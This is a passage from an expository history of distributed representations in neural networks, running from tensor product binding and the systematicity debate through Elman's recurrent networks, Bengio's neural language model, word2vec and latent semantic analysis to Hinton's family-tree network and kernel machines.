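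To find the agent of "John loves Mary", one multiplies the entries in each row by the agent role's pattern, (1, 1), and adds the products. The first row gives 1 + 1 = 2, the second 1 − 1 = 0 and the third 2 + 0 = 2. Dividing by the squared length of the role pattern, which is 2, gives (1, 0, 1), the pattern for John. Using the other role's pattern, (1, −1), gives (0, 1, 1), the pattern for Mary.

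This works without error because the two role patterns are orthogonal. If the agent role were (1, 0) and the patient role (0.6, 0.8), the same procedure would return John plus 0.6 of Mary. Smolensky proved that exact recovery is still possible as long as no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Here, the pattern (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role, so unbinding with it returns John alone. A network with more roles than role units can't meet this condition, so its errors increase gradually as it stores larger structures.

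Smolensky showed that most earlier ways of representing structure in networks were special cases of his tensor product representation. Hinton and colleagues, for example, gave each role its own group of units, which is equivalent to representing each role by a pattern with a single active unit. NETtalk's input does this for both the roles and the fillers, which are letters.

The method can confuse sentences that are stored together. The patterns for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" add up to the same total as those for "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary". Smolensky described a similar confusion between pairs of letters and noted that it disappears if each role depends on the neighbouring letter. By the same reasoning, John could fill the role "lover of Mary", which would keep the sentences distinct. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought there would be unmanageably many such fine-grained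 features, but the network can build this role's pattern by multiplying the patterns for "loves", "agent" and "Mary", so it does not need a new unit for every sentence.

The drawback is that the representation grows with each level of nesting. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, a simple structure takes 1,000 binding units. Putting that structure into a role of a larger one takes 10,000, and each further level multiplies the number by ten.

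Smolensky wanted many weak constraints to act on all the binding units in parallel. He thought a network that ran a program of symbolic rules on these patterns would be as brittle as any other symbolic system.

### A production system made of units

David Touretzky and Hinton built a network that runs symbolic rules. Their production system, first described in 1985, keeps a set of letter triples in memory and fires if–then rules that add or delete triples. The condition of each rule names two triples, and the network holds a candidate for each in a separate group of units. As in a Boltzmann machine, the network settles on the rule and the pair of triples that fit together best. Rules can include a variable, for instance to require that both triples begin with the same letter.

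The alphabet has 25 letters, which gives 15,625 triples, but the memory has only 2,000 units. Each unit responds to six letters in each of the three positions, and therefore to 216 triples, so a given triple turns on about 28 units. This is coarse coding applied to symbols. Smolensky analysed it as a tensor product with most of the binding units removed.

The code keeps the letters of a triple together. Suppose the memory holds (F, A, B) and (G, C, D) but not (F, C, B), which uses letters from both. A unit that responds to (F, C, B) also responds to (F, A, B) if A is among its six letters for the second position, and the probability of that is 5/24. The much smaller chance that it responds to (G, C, D) raises the probability that the unit is on to 0.24. About 7 of the 28 units for the absent triple will be on, compared with all 28 for a stored triple. Adding more triples turns on more of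 the units for absent triples, until the network can no longer distinguish them from stored ones.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this system without changing their view, since it implements a type of symbolic program. They cited a later Touretzky system as an openly acknowledged implementation. Chater and Oaksford thought the work on the production system mainly showed how hard it is to implement symbolic machinery in a network, and so how much the choice of hardware restricts theories of the mind.

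### Codes of a fixed size

A tensor product grows with every level of structure, which fits poorly with the reduced form that Hinton and colleagues wanted. Two methods from around 1990 keep the code the same size at every level.

Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory learns to compress its inputs, like the encoder network of 1986, but it can also take its own compressed codes as inputs. In the version that Chalmers used, 13 hidden units compress three input patterns of 13 units each, and 39 output units have to reproduce the input. To encode "Michael is loved by John", the network first compresses "is loved" into 13 numbers and "by John" into another 13, filling the empty places with a blank. It then compresses these two codes and the word "Michael" into a single code of 13 numbers. Repeatedly running the second half of the network unpacks this code.

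Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, which he introduced in 1991, need no learning. Take a filler (a, b, c) and a role (x, y, z). A tensor product would store nine products. Plate's method, called circular convolution, adds them in groups of three:

(ax + bz + cy, ay + bx + cz, az + by + cx)

The combined pattern is only as long as each pattern that forms it, so a network with 1,000 units per pattern needs 1,000 units for a binding instead of a million. The network can also use the combined pattern as a filler in a larger structure.

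The compression loses information, so reversing the operation returns only a noisy copy of the filler. For long random patterns, if a sum holds k pairs, the recovered pattern has a similarity of about 1/√(k + 1) to the right one, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. For two pairs, that is 0.58. With 1,000 units, the similarity between unrelated patterns rarely exceeds 0.1, so a separate memory of known patterns can identify the filler. But this memory has to contain every pattern the network may need to recover, including those of whole sentences used as fillers, so some of the structure has to be stored outside the sum.

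### From active to passive without unpacking

A network could decode such a pattern into its parts, apply a rule and encode the result, but its units would then be carrying out an ordinary symbolic procedure. In 1990, Chalmers tested whether a network could work directly on the compressed pattern.

His sentences had the form "John loves Michael" or "Michael is loved by John". With five possible words for each of the subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. He trained a compressor of Pollack's type on all 250 until it could encode and decode them correctly. He then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive. It learned from 75 randomly chosen pairs. When he gave it the other 50 active sentences, every output decoded to the correct passive. Training in the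 opposite direction worked equally well.

The second network never recovers "John" or "Michael", so a network can respond to structure without first separating the parts. It had not just memorised a list of pairs, because it handled 50 new sentences correctly.

But the test was easier than it sounds, because the compressor had already trained on the test sentences. The second network had trained on 75 of the 125 sentences, which almost certainly included every word in every position many times. A person who has heard a new name only as the subject of a sentence can immediately use it as the object. Robert Hadley called this ability strong systematicity in 1994, and Chalmers's experiment did not test it. Chalmers did not present his network as a model of learning, since people can form a passive without first seeing more than half of all possible sentences.

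### Possible or necessary?

In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin published a reply to Smolensky. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", so the part is there whenever the whole is. But in the table of binding units, no group of units carries John's pattern (1, 0, 1). Someone can calculate the pattern from the total, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something absent cannot cause anything. Chalmers's experiment is a good answer to this, because the output of his second network depended on who loved whom, although the codes did not contain the words as separate parts.

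Their other objection is harder to answer. They asked connectionists to explain "how systematicity could be necessary", not merely possible. An engineer can wire a network that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa, but can also wire one that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent something unrelated, such as the last of the Mohicans. If every human mind is systematic, something must rule out the second kind of network.

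Chalmers replied that the same is true of the brain, which would not support structured thought if its neurons were wired differently. He argued that the relevant question is whether normal development reliably leads to the right wiring. He conceded that connectionists had found networks with the right property but could not explain how development produces them.

Classical theories have a similar gap. A fully symbolic grammar could have one category for nouns that appear as subjects and another for nouns that appear as objects, so a speaker might be able to say "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". To exclude such grammars, Fodor and Pylyshyn cited Steven Pinker's evidence that children never go through a stage of treating the two positions differently. That fact about children does not follow from having symbols. Symbols make systematicity easy to build, but a Classical theory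 also has to explain why minds have grammars that produce it.

### The past tense and its input code

The best-known dispute over a particular PDP model was partly about how the model represented order. In chapter 18 of the PDP volumes, Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that learned to turn the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense. The network represented each sound's role by its neighbours and had no units for positions in the word. "Weed", for example, was a *w* at the start of the word before *ee*, an *ee* between *w* and *d*, and a *d* after *ee* at the end. Smolensky classed this as a tensor product in which the role patterns encode phonetic features of the neighbouring sounds, though Rumelhart and McClelland discarded many of the units to save space.

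The code suits the task because it makes the end of the word explicit, and the regular ending depends on the last sound of the stem, which is why "weeded", "buzzed" and "bussed" end differently. But it records only which sounds occur in which contexts, not their overall order. In their 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that it cannot distinguish *algal* from *algalgal*, two words of the Australian language Oykangand, because the longer word only repeats combinations already in the shorter one. It also gives "slit" and "silt" no combinations in common, although people hear them as similar.

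Smolensky calculated that a code with k neighbours on each side is guaranteed to distinguish all strings only up to a length of 2k + 1, or three sounds for the original model. As with the apes, the designer's choice of patterns determined which items the network would treat as alike. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought Pinker and Prince had made much the stronger case, but this part of Pinker and Prince's case applies to one input code, not to networks in general. In 1991 Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach built a past-tense network that assigned sounds to slots in a syllable template, and more recent networks process a word's sounds in sequence.

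### How language models keep roles apart

Today's language models regularly answer questions about who did what to whom, and they write and trace computer programs, which depend on matching variables to their values. The transformers behind them partly avoid the problem Hinton and colleagues started from. A transformer keeps a separate activity vector for each word of its input and applies the same weights to all of them, so different patterns for John and Mary can be present at the same time over the same kind of units. Hinton and colleagues had mentioned making multiple copies of the whole arrangement to represent several structures at once, but they looked for a method that needed fewer units and connections.

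The model still has to connect the right vectors. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models do this partly by adding matching label vectors to the words that belong together. If a text says that Alice lives in one city and Bob in another, swapping the labels makes the model give each person the other's city. This resembles the 1986 proposal to combine a pattern for identity with a pattern for place in a structure, but the model learned to do this without anyone designing it.

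In 2025, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer to follow chains of variable assignments, such as a = 3, b = a, c = b, among irrelevant ones. The network first guessed numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally learned a general procedure that used its activity vectors as an addressable memory. Such a memory is a basic component of a Classical machine, so the result gives some support to the second horn of the dilemma, that such a model merely implements a symbol system.

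Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Geiger examined nine language models on ten tasks, using lists of sentences such as "Ann loves pie". To answer "Who loves pie?", the models relied partly on the position of the relevant pair in the list. This became unreliable in the middle of lists with many pairs, and the models also used the word "pie" itself and a more direct pointer to "Ann". A conventional program that follows an address does not lose accuracy in the middle of a list. Language models therefore fit neither side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma well. They handle structure that the two thought unstructured networks could not, but they use a mixture of methods whose errors depend on the implementation.

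Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for necessity still matters. Also in 2025, Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that ordinary networks learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts when they are large enough and trained on enough data, but only if the training examples cover enough of the possible combinations. This suggests that systematicity depends on both the architecture and the training data.

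A model can also be systematic about facts in its input text but not about facts stored in its weights. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts that gave a person's name followed by a description, such as the composer of a certain piece. When asked who had composed the piece, the trained models named the right person no more often than chance, although models could answer such questions when the fact was in the input text. Hinton's family-tree network, which had two codes for each person, had a small version of the same gap.

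## From concept vectors to word embeddings and language models

Hinton's family-tree network started from a code in which every pair of people was equally different, and learned one in which similar people had similar patterns. Language models start the same way, but with words or pieces of words instead of people.

### Reading a row from a table

In a small example of this first step, three input units stand for three people and connect to two hidden units, so the weights form a table with one row per person.

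| Person | Weight to hidden unit 1 | Weight to hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colin | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Victoria | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| James | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Victoria's one-hot input is (0, 1, 0). The first hidden unit receives 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.6) = 0.8, and the second receives 0.5 by the same calculation with its own weights. These two numbers are Victoria's row in the weight table. Multiplying a one-hot input by a table of weights always copies one row, because the zeros in the input remove all the others.

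Hinton's table had 24 rows, one for each person, and six columns. The rest of the calculation was identical for everyone, so a person's row determined that person's code. Every large language model has such a table at its input, called an embedding matrix, and each row is called an embedding. Programs read a word's row directly instead of multiplying the input by the whole table. With 16,383 words and 60 numbers for each, the multiplication would take nearly a million steps per word, while reading the row takes 60.

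Back-propagation also changes only one row of this table at a time. The derivative for a weight has the sending unit's activity as a factor, and that activity is zero for everyone not in the question. Training on a fact about Colin therefore changes Colin's row and the later weights that everyone shares.

In a footnote, Hinton compared his input units to words, whose forms reveal very little about how to represent the concepts they stand for. Simple words with similar meanings rarely look alike. He added that real words would need a far more complex process than the one in his simulations. A word such as "bank" has several meanings, and only the rest of the sentence shows which one applies, so a table with one row per word is not enough.

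### What people expected in 1983

Nobody wrote the numbers in Hinton's table by hand, which went against a common assumption about how machines would come to handle meaning. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983 for a magazine article on AI. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming, like most people in the field, that a person would have to explain the meanings of words to the machine and deliberately build in the connection between the two.

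An earlier account, Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI’s Emerging Power*, shows where Wright got this impression. The finished article did not mention Hinton. Its example of a neural network came from Jerome Feldman, the advocate of compact codes, and used the sentence "John threw a ball for charity". "Threw" had one node for hurling and another for hosting, and "ball" had one for a sphere and another for a dance. The dance node had a link to "charity" and the sphere node did not, so the network settled on hosting a dance. Wright assumed that someone who knew the meanings had set up the nodes and links, though he is not certain that Feldman's model worked that way.

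Wright also doubts that Hinton saw the full implications of his own approach in 1983, and the record of those years supports that doubt. Hinton's 1984 technical report left open how a network should choose its patterns, and McClelland and Rumelhart were still writing their patterns by hand in 1985. In a 2018 lecture, by contrast, Hinton said that translation systems work better if they start with no linguistic knowledge, and that the knowledge they end up with "wasn't put in by people".

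### Learning from the next word

Hinton still had to turn each family relationship into a three-part fact. Jeffrey Elman, a colleague of Rumelhart's in San Diego, removed that step. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), he gave a network a stream of words, one at a time, and used back-propagation to train it to predict the next one. Each next word in the stream served as the right answer, so nobody had to prepare answers. He later called this "self-supervised learning", now the usual name for how developers train language models on text.

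The network stored information about earlier words in an extra group of context units. After each word, it copied its hidden activity into these units, and the copy helped determine the hidden activity for the next word. Each hidden pattern therefore combined the current word with some information about the words before it.

Elman's program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. He joined them into an unbroken stream of 27,354 words and ran it through the network six times. Each word had its own input unit, so a word's input did not show whether it was a noun. The network had 150 hidden units, far more than it needed to tell 29 words apart, so a lack of units did not force it to find categories.

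Nobody could predict such a stream exactly, because many words can follow "woman". Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with how often each word had followed the same beginning in the training sentences. The average cosine between the two lists of numbers was 0.916, where 1 means exactly proportional.

He then averaged the hidden patterns for each word over all its occurrences and grouped the 29 averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, verbs divided by whether they take an object, and nouns divided into living and non-living things. The living things divided into people and animals, and the non-living things included separate groups for food and for things that break. Elman added a warning from Tony Plate, the inventor of holographic reduced representations, that averaging could make nouns look alike even if the network had learned little about them. Each hidden pattern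 depends on the preceding words, and nouns tend to follow the same kinds of words. The groups are therefore weaker evidence of what the network learned than they seem.

Elman's *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991) moved on to sentences with relative clauses, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", despite the singular noun and verb between them. After "chases", the network correctly predicted a plural verb and did not predict an object, because "boys" is already the object of "chases". Elman found a direction in the space of hidden activities that recorded whether the main subject was singular or plural. The difference lasted through the relative clause and disappeared after the main verb.

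This network had 70 units in its main hidden layer. Each word, encoded as a one-hot vector, first passed through a layer of ten units, which gave the network an embedding table with ten numbers per word. The network's memory for sentence structure faded after about three levels of nested clauses. In pilot runs, it learned the task only when Elman began with simple sentences rather than including complex ones from the start. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks successfully without starting simple, so this requirement may have depended on details of Elman's set-up.

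### Cats, dogs and sentences nobody has seen

Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal applied learned vectors to ordinary text because it wanted a better statistical language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word. Speech recognisers used such programs to choose between candidate sentences. The standard kind was the n-gram model, which counts how often short strings of words occur in a large text. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it.

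*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) starts from the large number of possible word sequences. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ different strings of ten words, so almost every long string a model is given is absent from its training data. An n-gram model then falls back on shorter strings, and it cannot use similarities between words.

If the training text contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom", a model should treat "A dog was running in a room" as almost as likely. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, and so do the other matching words, a network whose output changes smoothly with its input will give the two sentences similar probabilities. The sentences differ in six words, so mixing those words gives 2⁶ = 64 sentences, and training on any one of them makes the other 63 more probable. With ten interchangeable words in each of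 the six places, there would be a million sentences.

The network looks up the vectors of the last few words in a single table, joins them end to end into one long list x, and calculates a score for every word in the vocabulary:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

Here b and d are biases, W, U and H are tables of weights, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

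P(next word is i) = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ)

Training adjusts the word vectors together with the other weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. A word has the same vector wherever it occurs among the preceding words, but the output layer has separate weights for each word.

Bengio and colleagues evaluated their language model by its perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 250 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among 250 equally likely words. They tested theirs on the Brown corpus, a varied collection of English texts, and on Associated Press news.

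| Text | Words in training text | Neural network, averaged with a trigram model | Best n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus | 800,000 | 252 | 312 |
| Associated Press news | 14 million | 109 | 117 |

The same network without the trigram model scored 276 on the Brown corpus, still well ahead of the best n-gram model's 312. That n-gram model sorted words into 500 classes, so it also used similarity between words, but only by assigning each word to one class, which helped less than the vectors did. Extending the context from two words to four improved the neural network but made almost no difference to the n-gram models. On the news text, the network's lead was much smaller, about 8%, and training took three weeks on 40 processors. Models based on counting improve with more data, which partly explains why n-gram models remained in use for another decade.

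In an earlier version of the work, presented in 2000, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent tested whether the vectors have to be learned for the task. They counted how often each word occurred in about 9,000 frequent contexts and compressed the counts to 30 numbers per word. With these vectors held fixed, the network's perplexity on the Brown corpus was 345.8, barely better than a smoothed trigram model's 348. When training could also change the vectors, perplexity fell to 265.

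Bengio and colleagues credited Hinton's 1986 paper and Elman's 1990 paper with the idea of learning distributed representations for symbols. They claimed novelty for the scale of their work and for using such vectors to model the statistics of real text.

### word2vec and its analogies

Scoring every word in the vocabulary took up 99.7% of the calculations in Bengio's network on the news text. At Google, Tomas Mikolov, Greg Corrado and colleagues set out to learn word vectors with far less computation. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), they removed the hidden layer. Removing it from Bengio's network had made predictions worse, raising perplexity from 268 to 310, but Mikolov's group wanted the vectors, and reasoned that a simpler model could learn from much more text.

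Their software, word2vec, offers two methods. The first averages the vectors of the four words before and the four words after a gap, and predicts the missing word. The second, skip-gram, takes one word and predicts the words around it. Each word w has two vectors, v for when it is the given word and v′ for when it is the one to predict, much as each person in the family-tree network had one code for questions and another for answers. In skip-gram, the probability of finding word o near word i is

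P(o | i) = exp(v′ₒ · vᵢ) / Σ_w exp(v′_w · vᵢ)

where the dot means multiplying matching elements and adding the products. The sum at the bottom covers the whole vocabulary, which can run to millions of words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoided it with negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws k random words and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. It maximises

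log σ(v′ₒ · vᵢ) + Σ log σ(−v′ₙ · vᵢ)

where σ is the S-shaped function of 1986, and the sum runs over the k random words n. One computer could then process more than 100 billion words in a day.

The vectors became famous for their arithmetic. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 8,869 questions about meaning, such as matching countries to their capitals, and 10,675 about grammar, such as "great" to "greater". An answer counted only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. They compared four ways of learning vectors of 640 numbers from the same 320 million words:

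| Method | Meaning questions right | Grammar questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, related to Elman's | 9% | 36% |
| Network of Bengio's type | 23% | 53% |
| word2vec, predicting the middle word | 24% | 64% |
| word2vec, skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

These scores depend on excluding the three words in the question from the search for the nearest word, a rule that popular accounts usually leave out. In 2016 Tal Linzen showed that without this rule the nearest word is usually one of those three, and accuracy falls sharply. The difference between "woman" and "man" is often too small to move the result away from "king", so "queen" is chosen as the nearest remaining word. The vectors do record some relations as consistent directions, but the arithmetic is less exact than "king − man + woman = queen" suggests.

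The sum of two word vectors tends to lie close to the vectors of words related to both. Mikolov and colleagues explained that a word's vector reflects the logarithm of the probabilities of its neighbours, so adding two vectors corresponds to multiplying those probabilities, and only words likely to appear near both score well. The nearest entries to "Russian" plus "river" were "Moscow" and then "Volga River". The sum ignores word order, and it fails for names such as "Air Canada", whose meaning does not follow from the parts. Mikolov's group treated frequent phrases as single words. On a test with such phrases, their best model reached 72% accuracy after training on about 33 billion words.

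"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" (2013), one of the word2vec papers, traces word vectors back to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. Word2vec kept only the table of vectors and the training by prediction error from that work. It has no layer of units in which features interact.

### The line that came from counting

Another tradition arrived at word vectors without neural networks. In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, an idea linguists call the distributional hypothesis. "Distributional" is easily confused with "distributed". A distributional representation is derived from the contexts in which a word occurs, while a distributed one is a pattern over shared units. The 68 hand-written features in Hinton and Shallice's reading model were distributed but not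 distributional. Sorting words into 500 classes by their contexts is distributional but not distributed, because each word gets a single label, whereas word vectors derived from text are both.

In 1990 Scott Deerwester, Susan Dumais and colleagues published latent semantic analysis, a method for searching documents that addresses the problem of synonyms, such as a search for "car" missing a document that uses only "automobile". The method makes a table of how often each word occurs in each document, breaks it into modes with the singular value decomposition, and keeps only the strongest modes. Saxe and colleagues later used the same decomposition to analyse learning in networks. Suppose one document contains "car" and "engine", a second contains "automobile" and "engine", and a third contains "flower" and "petal". If the method keeps the two strongest modes, a search for "car" matches the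 first two documents equally, because both contain "engine".

| Word | Counts in documents 1, 2 and 3 | Values after keeping the two strongest modes |
|---|---|---|
| car | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| automobile | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| engine | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| flower | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| petal | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The weakest mode was the contrast between the first two documents. Without it, "car" and "automobile" have the same values even though they never occur together, so a search for either finds both documents. In 1997 Thomas Landauer and Dumais applied the method to an encyclopaedia and tested it on 80 synonym questions from an English exam for foreign students. It got 64% right, about the same as applicants from non-English-speaking countries.

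The two traditions turned out to be closer than they looked. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling is aiming for. Suppose that the text contains N pairs of neighbouring words, of which n(i) involve the given word i, n(o) involve the neighbour o, and n(i, o) involve both. If the vectors are long enough to fit every pair independently, the objective is at its best when

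v′ₒ · vᵢ = log [N n(i, o) / (n(i) n(o))] − log k

The first term, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. If one word occurs 1,000 times in a million pairs and another occurs 2,000 times, we would expect them to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 100 times, the ratio is 50, and with five random words per real pair the target is log 50 − log 5, or about 2.3. The program never builds the table of these targets, but it learns two sets of vectors whose product approximates it. With only a few hundred numbers per word, the product can't match the table exactly.

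Levy and Goldberg then built the table explicitly and compressed it with the singular value decomposition. The resulting vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on tests of word similarity but worse on analogies. In another paper that year, they found that analogy arithmetic also works on plain counts. In 2015, with Ido Dagan, they reported that much of word2vec's remaining advantage came from settings, such as how to treat rare words, that also improve the counting methods. Good word vectors therefore do not require a neural network, and their success cannot by itself show that the 1986 approach was right. For prediction, however, Bengio's experiment with fixed vectors suggests that learning in the network does matter, since vectors made from counts were little use until the network could change them.

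### Is the family-tree network an ancestor of language models?

Hinton has argued in recent lectures that today's large language models descend from a small one built in 1985. The abstract of his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, calls it "a tiny language model". It learned to convert symbols into features and how these features should interact to predict the features of the next word. In Hinton's account, this united the two theories of meaning he had contrasted in 1986, one based on features and the other on relations between words.

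Hinton made the same argument in Las Vegas in August 2024. According to Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, he said he had introduced the model "as a theory of how people learn what words mean", not as language technology. He gave its size as about 1,000 weights, though the network in the 1986 paper was smaller.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is useful for comparison because the company published its dimensions. Later models are larger, and many accept hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input.

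| | Family-tree network | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 24 people, 12 relationships | 50,257 tokens |
| Numbers in each item's vector | 6 | 12,288 |
| Longest input | 2 items | 2,048 tokens |
| Weights | 576 | 175 billion |
| Training material | 100 facts | about 300 billion tokens |
| Source of the error signal | the third item of a fact | the next token |

Bengio's language model kept three things from Hinton's network. It begins by looking up learned vectors, it uses the error in predicting a missing item to train those vectors together with the rest of the weights, and it passes the vectors through layers of units that detect combinations of features. Word2vec has no such layers. Bengio's group also cited Hinton's paper and presented its own model as a large-scale use of the same idea.

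The 1986 work most clearly lacked attention, a mechanism that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced for translation in 2014 and that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google made the basis of the transformer in 2017. In *About that Nobel Prize in Physics*, the philosopher Peter Ludlow illustrates it with the sentence "Fido loves his master". The model computes a query from the vector for "his" and a key from the vector for "Fido", and how well they match determines how much information passes from "Fido" to "his". In Hinton's network, each input had a set place, and its influence on the next layer depended on fixed weights. With attention, the strength of the connection between two words depends on the words themselves, so the model can handle a text of any length up to its limit. Attention also lets a model use the rest of the sentence to work out the meaning of "bank", the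 task that Hinton had set aside in his footnote.

The 1986 network was also not described as a language model until later. The paper is about concepts and facts, and mentions natural language mainly in that footnote. Its network never predicted the second item of a fact from the first. Hinton wrote that he would have preferred a network that could fill in any one of the three terms, but chose the simpler task because a larger network would have learned more slowly. Predicting what comes next has a separate history. Claude Shannon estimated the predictability of English around 1950, and speech engineers developed the n-gram models that Bengio's group set out to beat. Elman's network, which read a running stream of words, is closer to a modern language model than Hinton's. The family-tree network is best seen as the source of one essential part of modern language models, learning vectors for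 symbols through prediction.

### Critics of the larger claim

Hinton goes further and says that large language models understand language in much the same way as people do. Ludlow rejects this by analogy with aeroplanes, which fly but teach us little about how birds do. He draws on a 2023 essay by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull, who called ChatGPT a statistical engine for pattern matching and pointed out that children learn a language from very little data. Their description of a program that only extrapolates the most likely response fits poorly with what language models have done since, including writing working software. Their objection about data is stronger, because a child hears ten million words a year on a generous estimate, and would need more than 20,000 years to hear GPT-3's training text at that rate.

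Ludlow also questions how much of these systems' knowledge comes without human help. After learning to predict text, models such as ChatGPT train on answers written by people and on people's rankings of their outputs. This later training qualifies Hinton's remark that people did not put the knowledge in, though most of a model's word vectors take shape in the earlier stage, when it learns only by predicting the next token.

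Hinton grants in the University of Bristol abstract that copies of a digital network can study different data and then combine what they have learned by averaging their weights, which people cannot do. In 1986 he also denied that back-propagation was a plausible model of learning in brains, so the fact that language models descend from the family-tree network is no independent reason to think they understand words as people do.

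### What the Nobel committee credited

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, who in 1982 had described a network that stores patterns as stable states. The announcement, which Ludlow quotes, credits Hinton with using tools from statistical physics in 1983–1985 to create the Boltzmann machine, which can learn to recognise characteristic elements in data, and mentions its value for classifying and creating images. Many people instead took Hinton's share as a reward for the ideas behind ChatGPT.

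Ludlow objects that Boltzmann machines play hardly any part in today's language models, and that the Nobel organisation's teaching materials encourage the public to think otherwise. He is right about current models, which learn by back-propagation, not by the Boltzmann machine's much slower rule. But he gives less weight to the machine's history. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues used a simplified version to train networks one layer at a time, which helped revive interest in deep networks. Researchers later found that they could train deep networks without this step.

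The committee's longer scientific background paper also describes the 1986 work on back-propagation and names Rumelhart and Williams alongside Hinton. Rumelhart died in 2011, and the Nobel rules do not allow a committee to choose someone who has died.

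## Why deep learning researchers adopted distributed codes

In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that machine-learning researchers had "largely forsaken" neural networks by the late 1990s, about ten years after the 1986 papers, and that specialists in computer vision and speech recognition ignored them. Networks with many layers returned between 2006 and 2012 under the name of deep learning. Their supporters justified them partly by arguing that a learner with a distributed code, whose units stand for shared features, can distinguish far more cases than a learner that needs a separate unit for each case.

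### Out of favour

Most researchers thought that a network could not learn several stages of useful features without a lot of built-in knowledge, and that back-propagation would get stuck in poor local minima. Experience seemed to support them. Bengio and LeCun (2007) wrote in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that nearly all neural-network research used a single hidden layer because networks with more than two or three layers were so hard to train.

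The main alternative was the kernel machine, which compares each new case with stored examples. Its best-known form, the support vector machine, has an error surface with a single minimum, so training always finds the best weights. Bengio and Vincent (2004) attributed its popularity partly to its relatively good results on high-dimensional data.

The fear of local minima turned out to be mostly wrong. LeCun and colleagues reported that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality, whatever their starting weights. This fits the guess in the 1986 *Nature* paper that extra connections provide paths around the barriers. Neural networks also never disappeared completely. By the late 1990s, convolutional networks were reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States. Like the T–C network, they apply the same weights at every position in an image.

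### Matching against stored examples

A kernel machine with the common Gaussian kernel classifies a new case x by the sign of

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / σ²)

The xᵢ are training examples, which serve as templates, the αᵢ are their weights, b is a constant, and σ sets how fast an example's influence fades with distance. An example's influence is 37% of its maximum at a distance of σ and about 0.01% at 3σ, so the answer depends mostly on nearby examples.

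This works badly when the distance between inputs is a poor guide to their meaning. Bengio and LeCun noted that an image of a U shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with a U shifted by a few pixels. The machine therefore needs examples of U in many positions.

In 2005 Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, calculated the minimum number of templates a local kernel machine needs for some tasks. If a straight line through the data crosses the border between two classes 2k times, the machine needs at least k templates, even if the crossings follow a simple, regular pattern. Their other example was parity, the task of deciding whether a string of d bits has an even number of ones. If the templates are placed on the strings themselves, the machine needs at least 2^(d−1) templates, or 524,288 for 20 bits.

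A network with 20 hidden units can do the same task. The first hidden unit turns on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. Their weights to the output alternate between +1 and −1, so the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 when three inputs are on and 0 when four are on. Most of the hidden units turn on for at least a quarter of the million possible strings. Rumelhart and colleagues found in 1986 that a small network could learn a solution of this kind.

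The comparison has two weaknesses. First, if the machine can place its templates anywhere, instead of only on the strings, d + 1 templates are enough to compute parity. Second, a compact solution may be hard to find. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that gradient-based training gets almost no useful signal when a network also has to learn which of many bits determine the parity.

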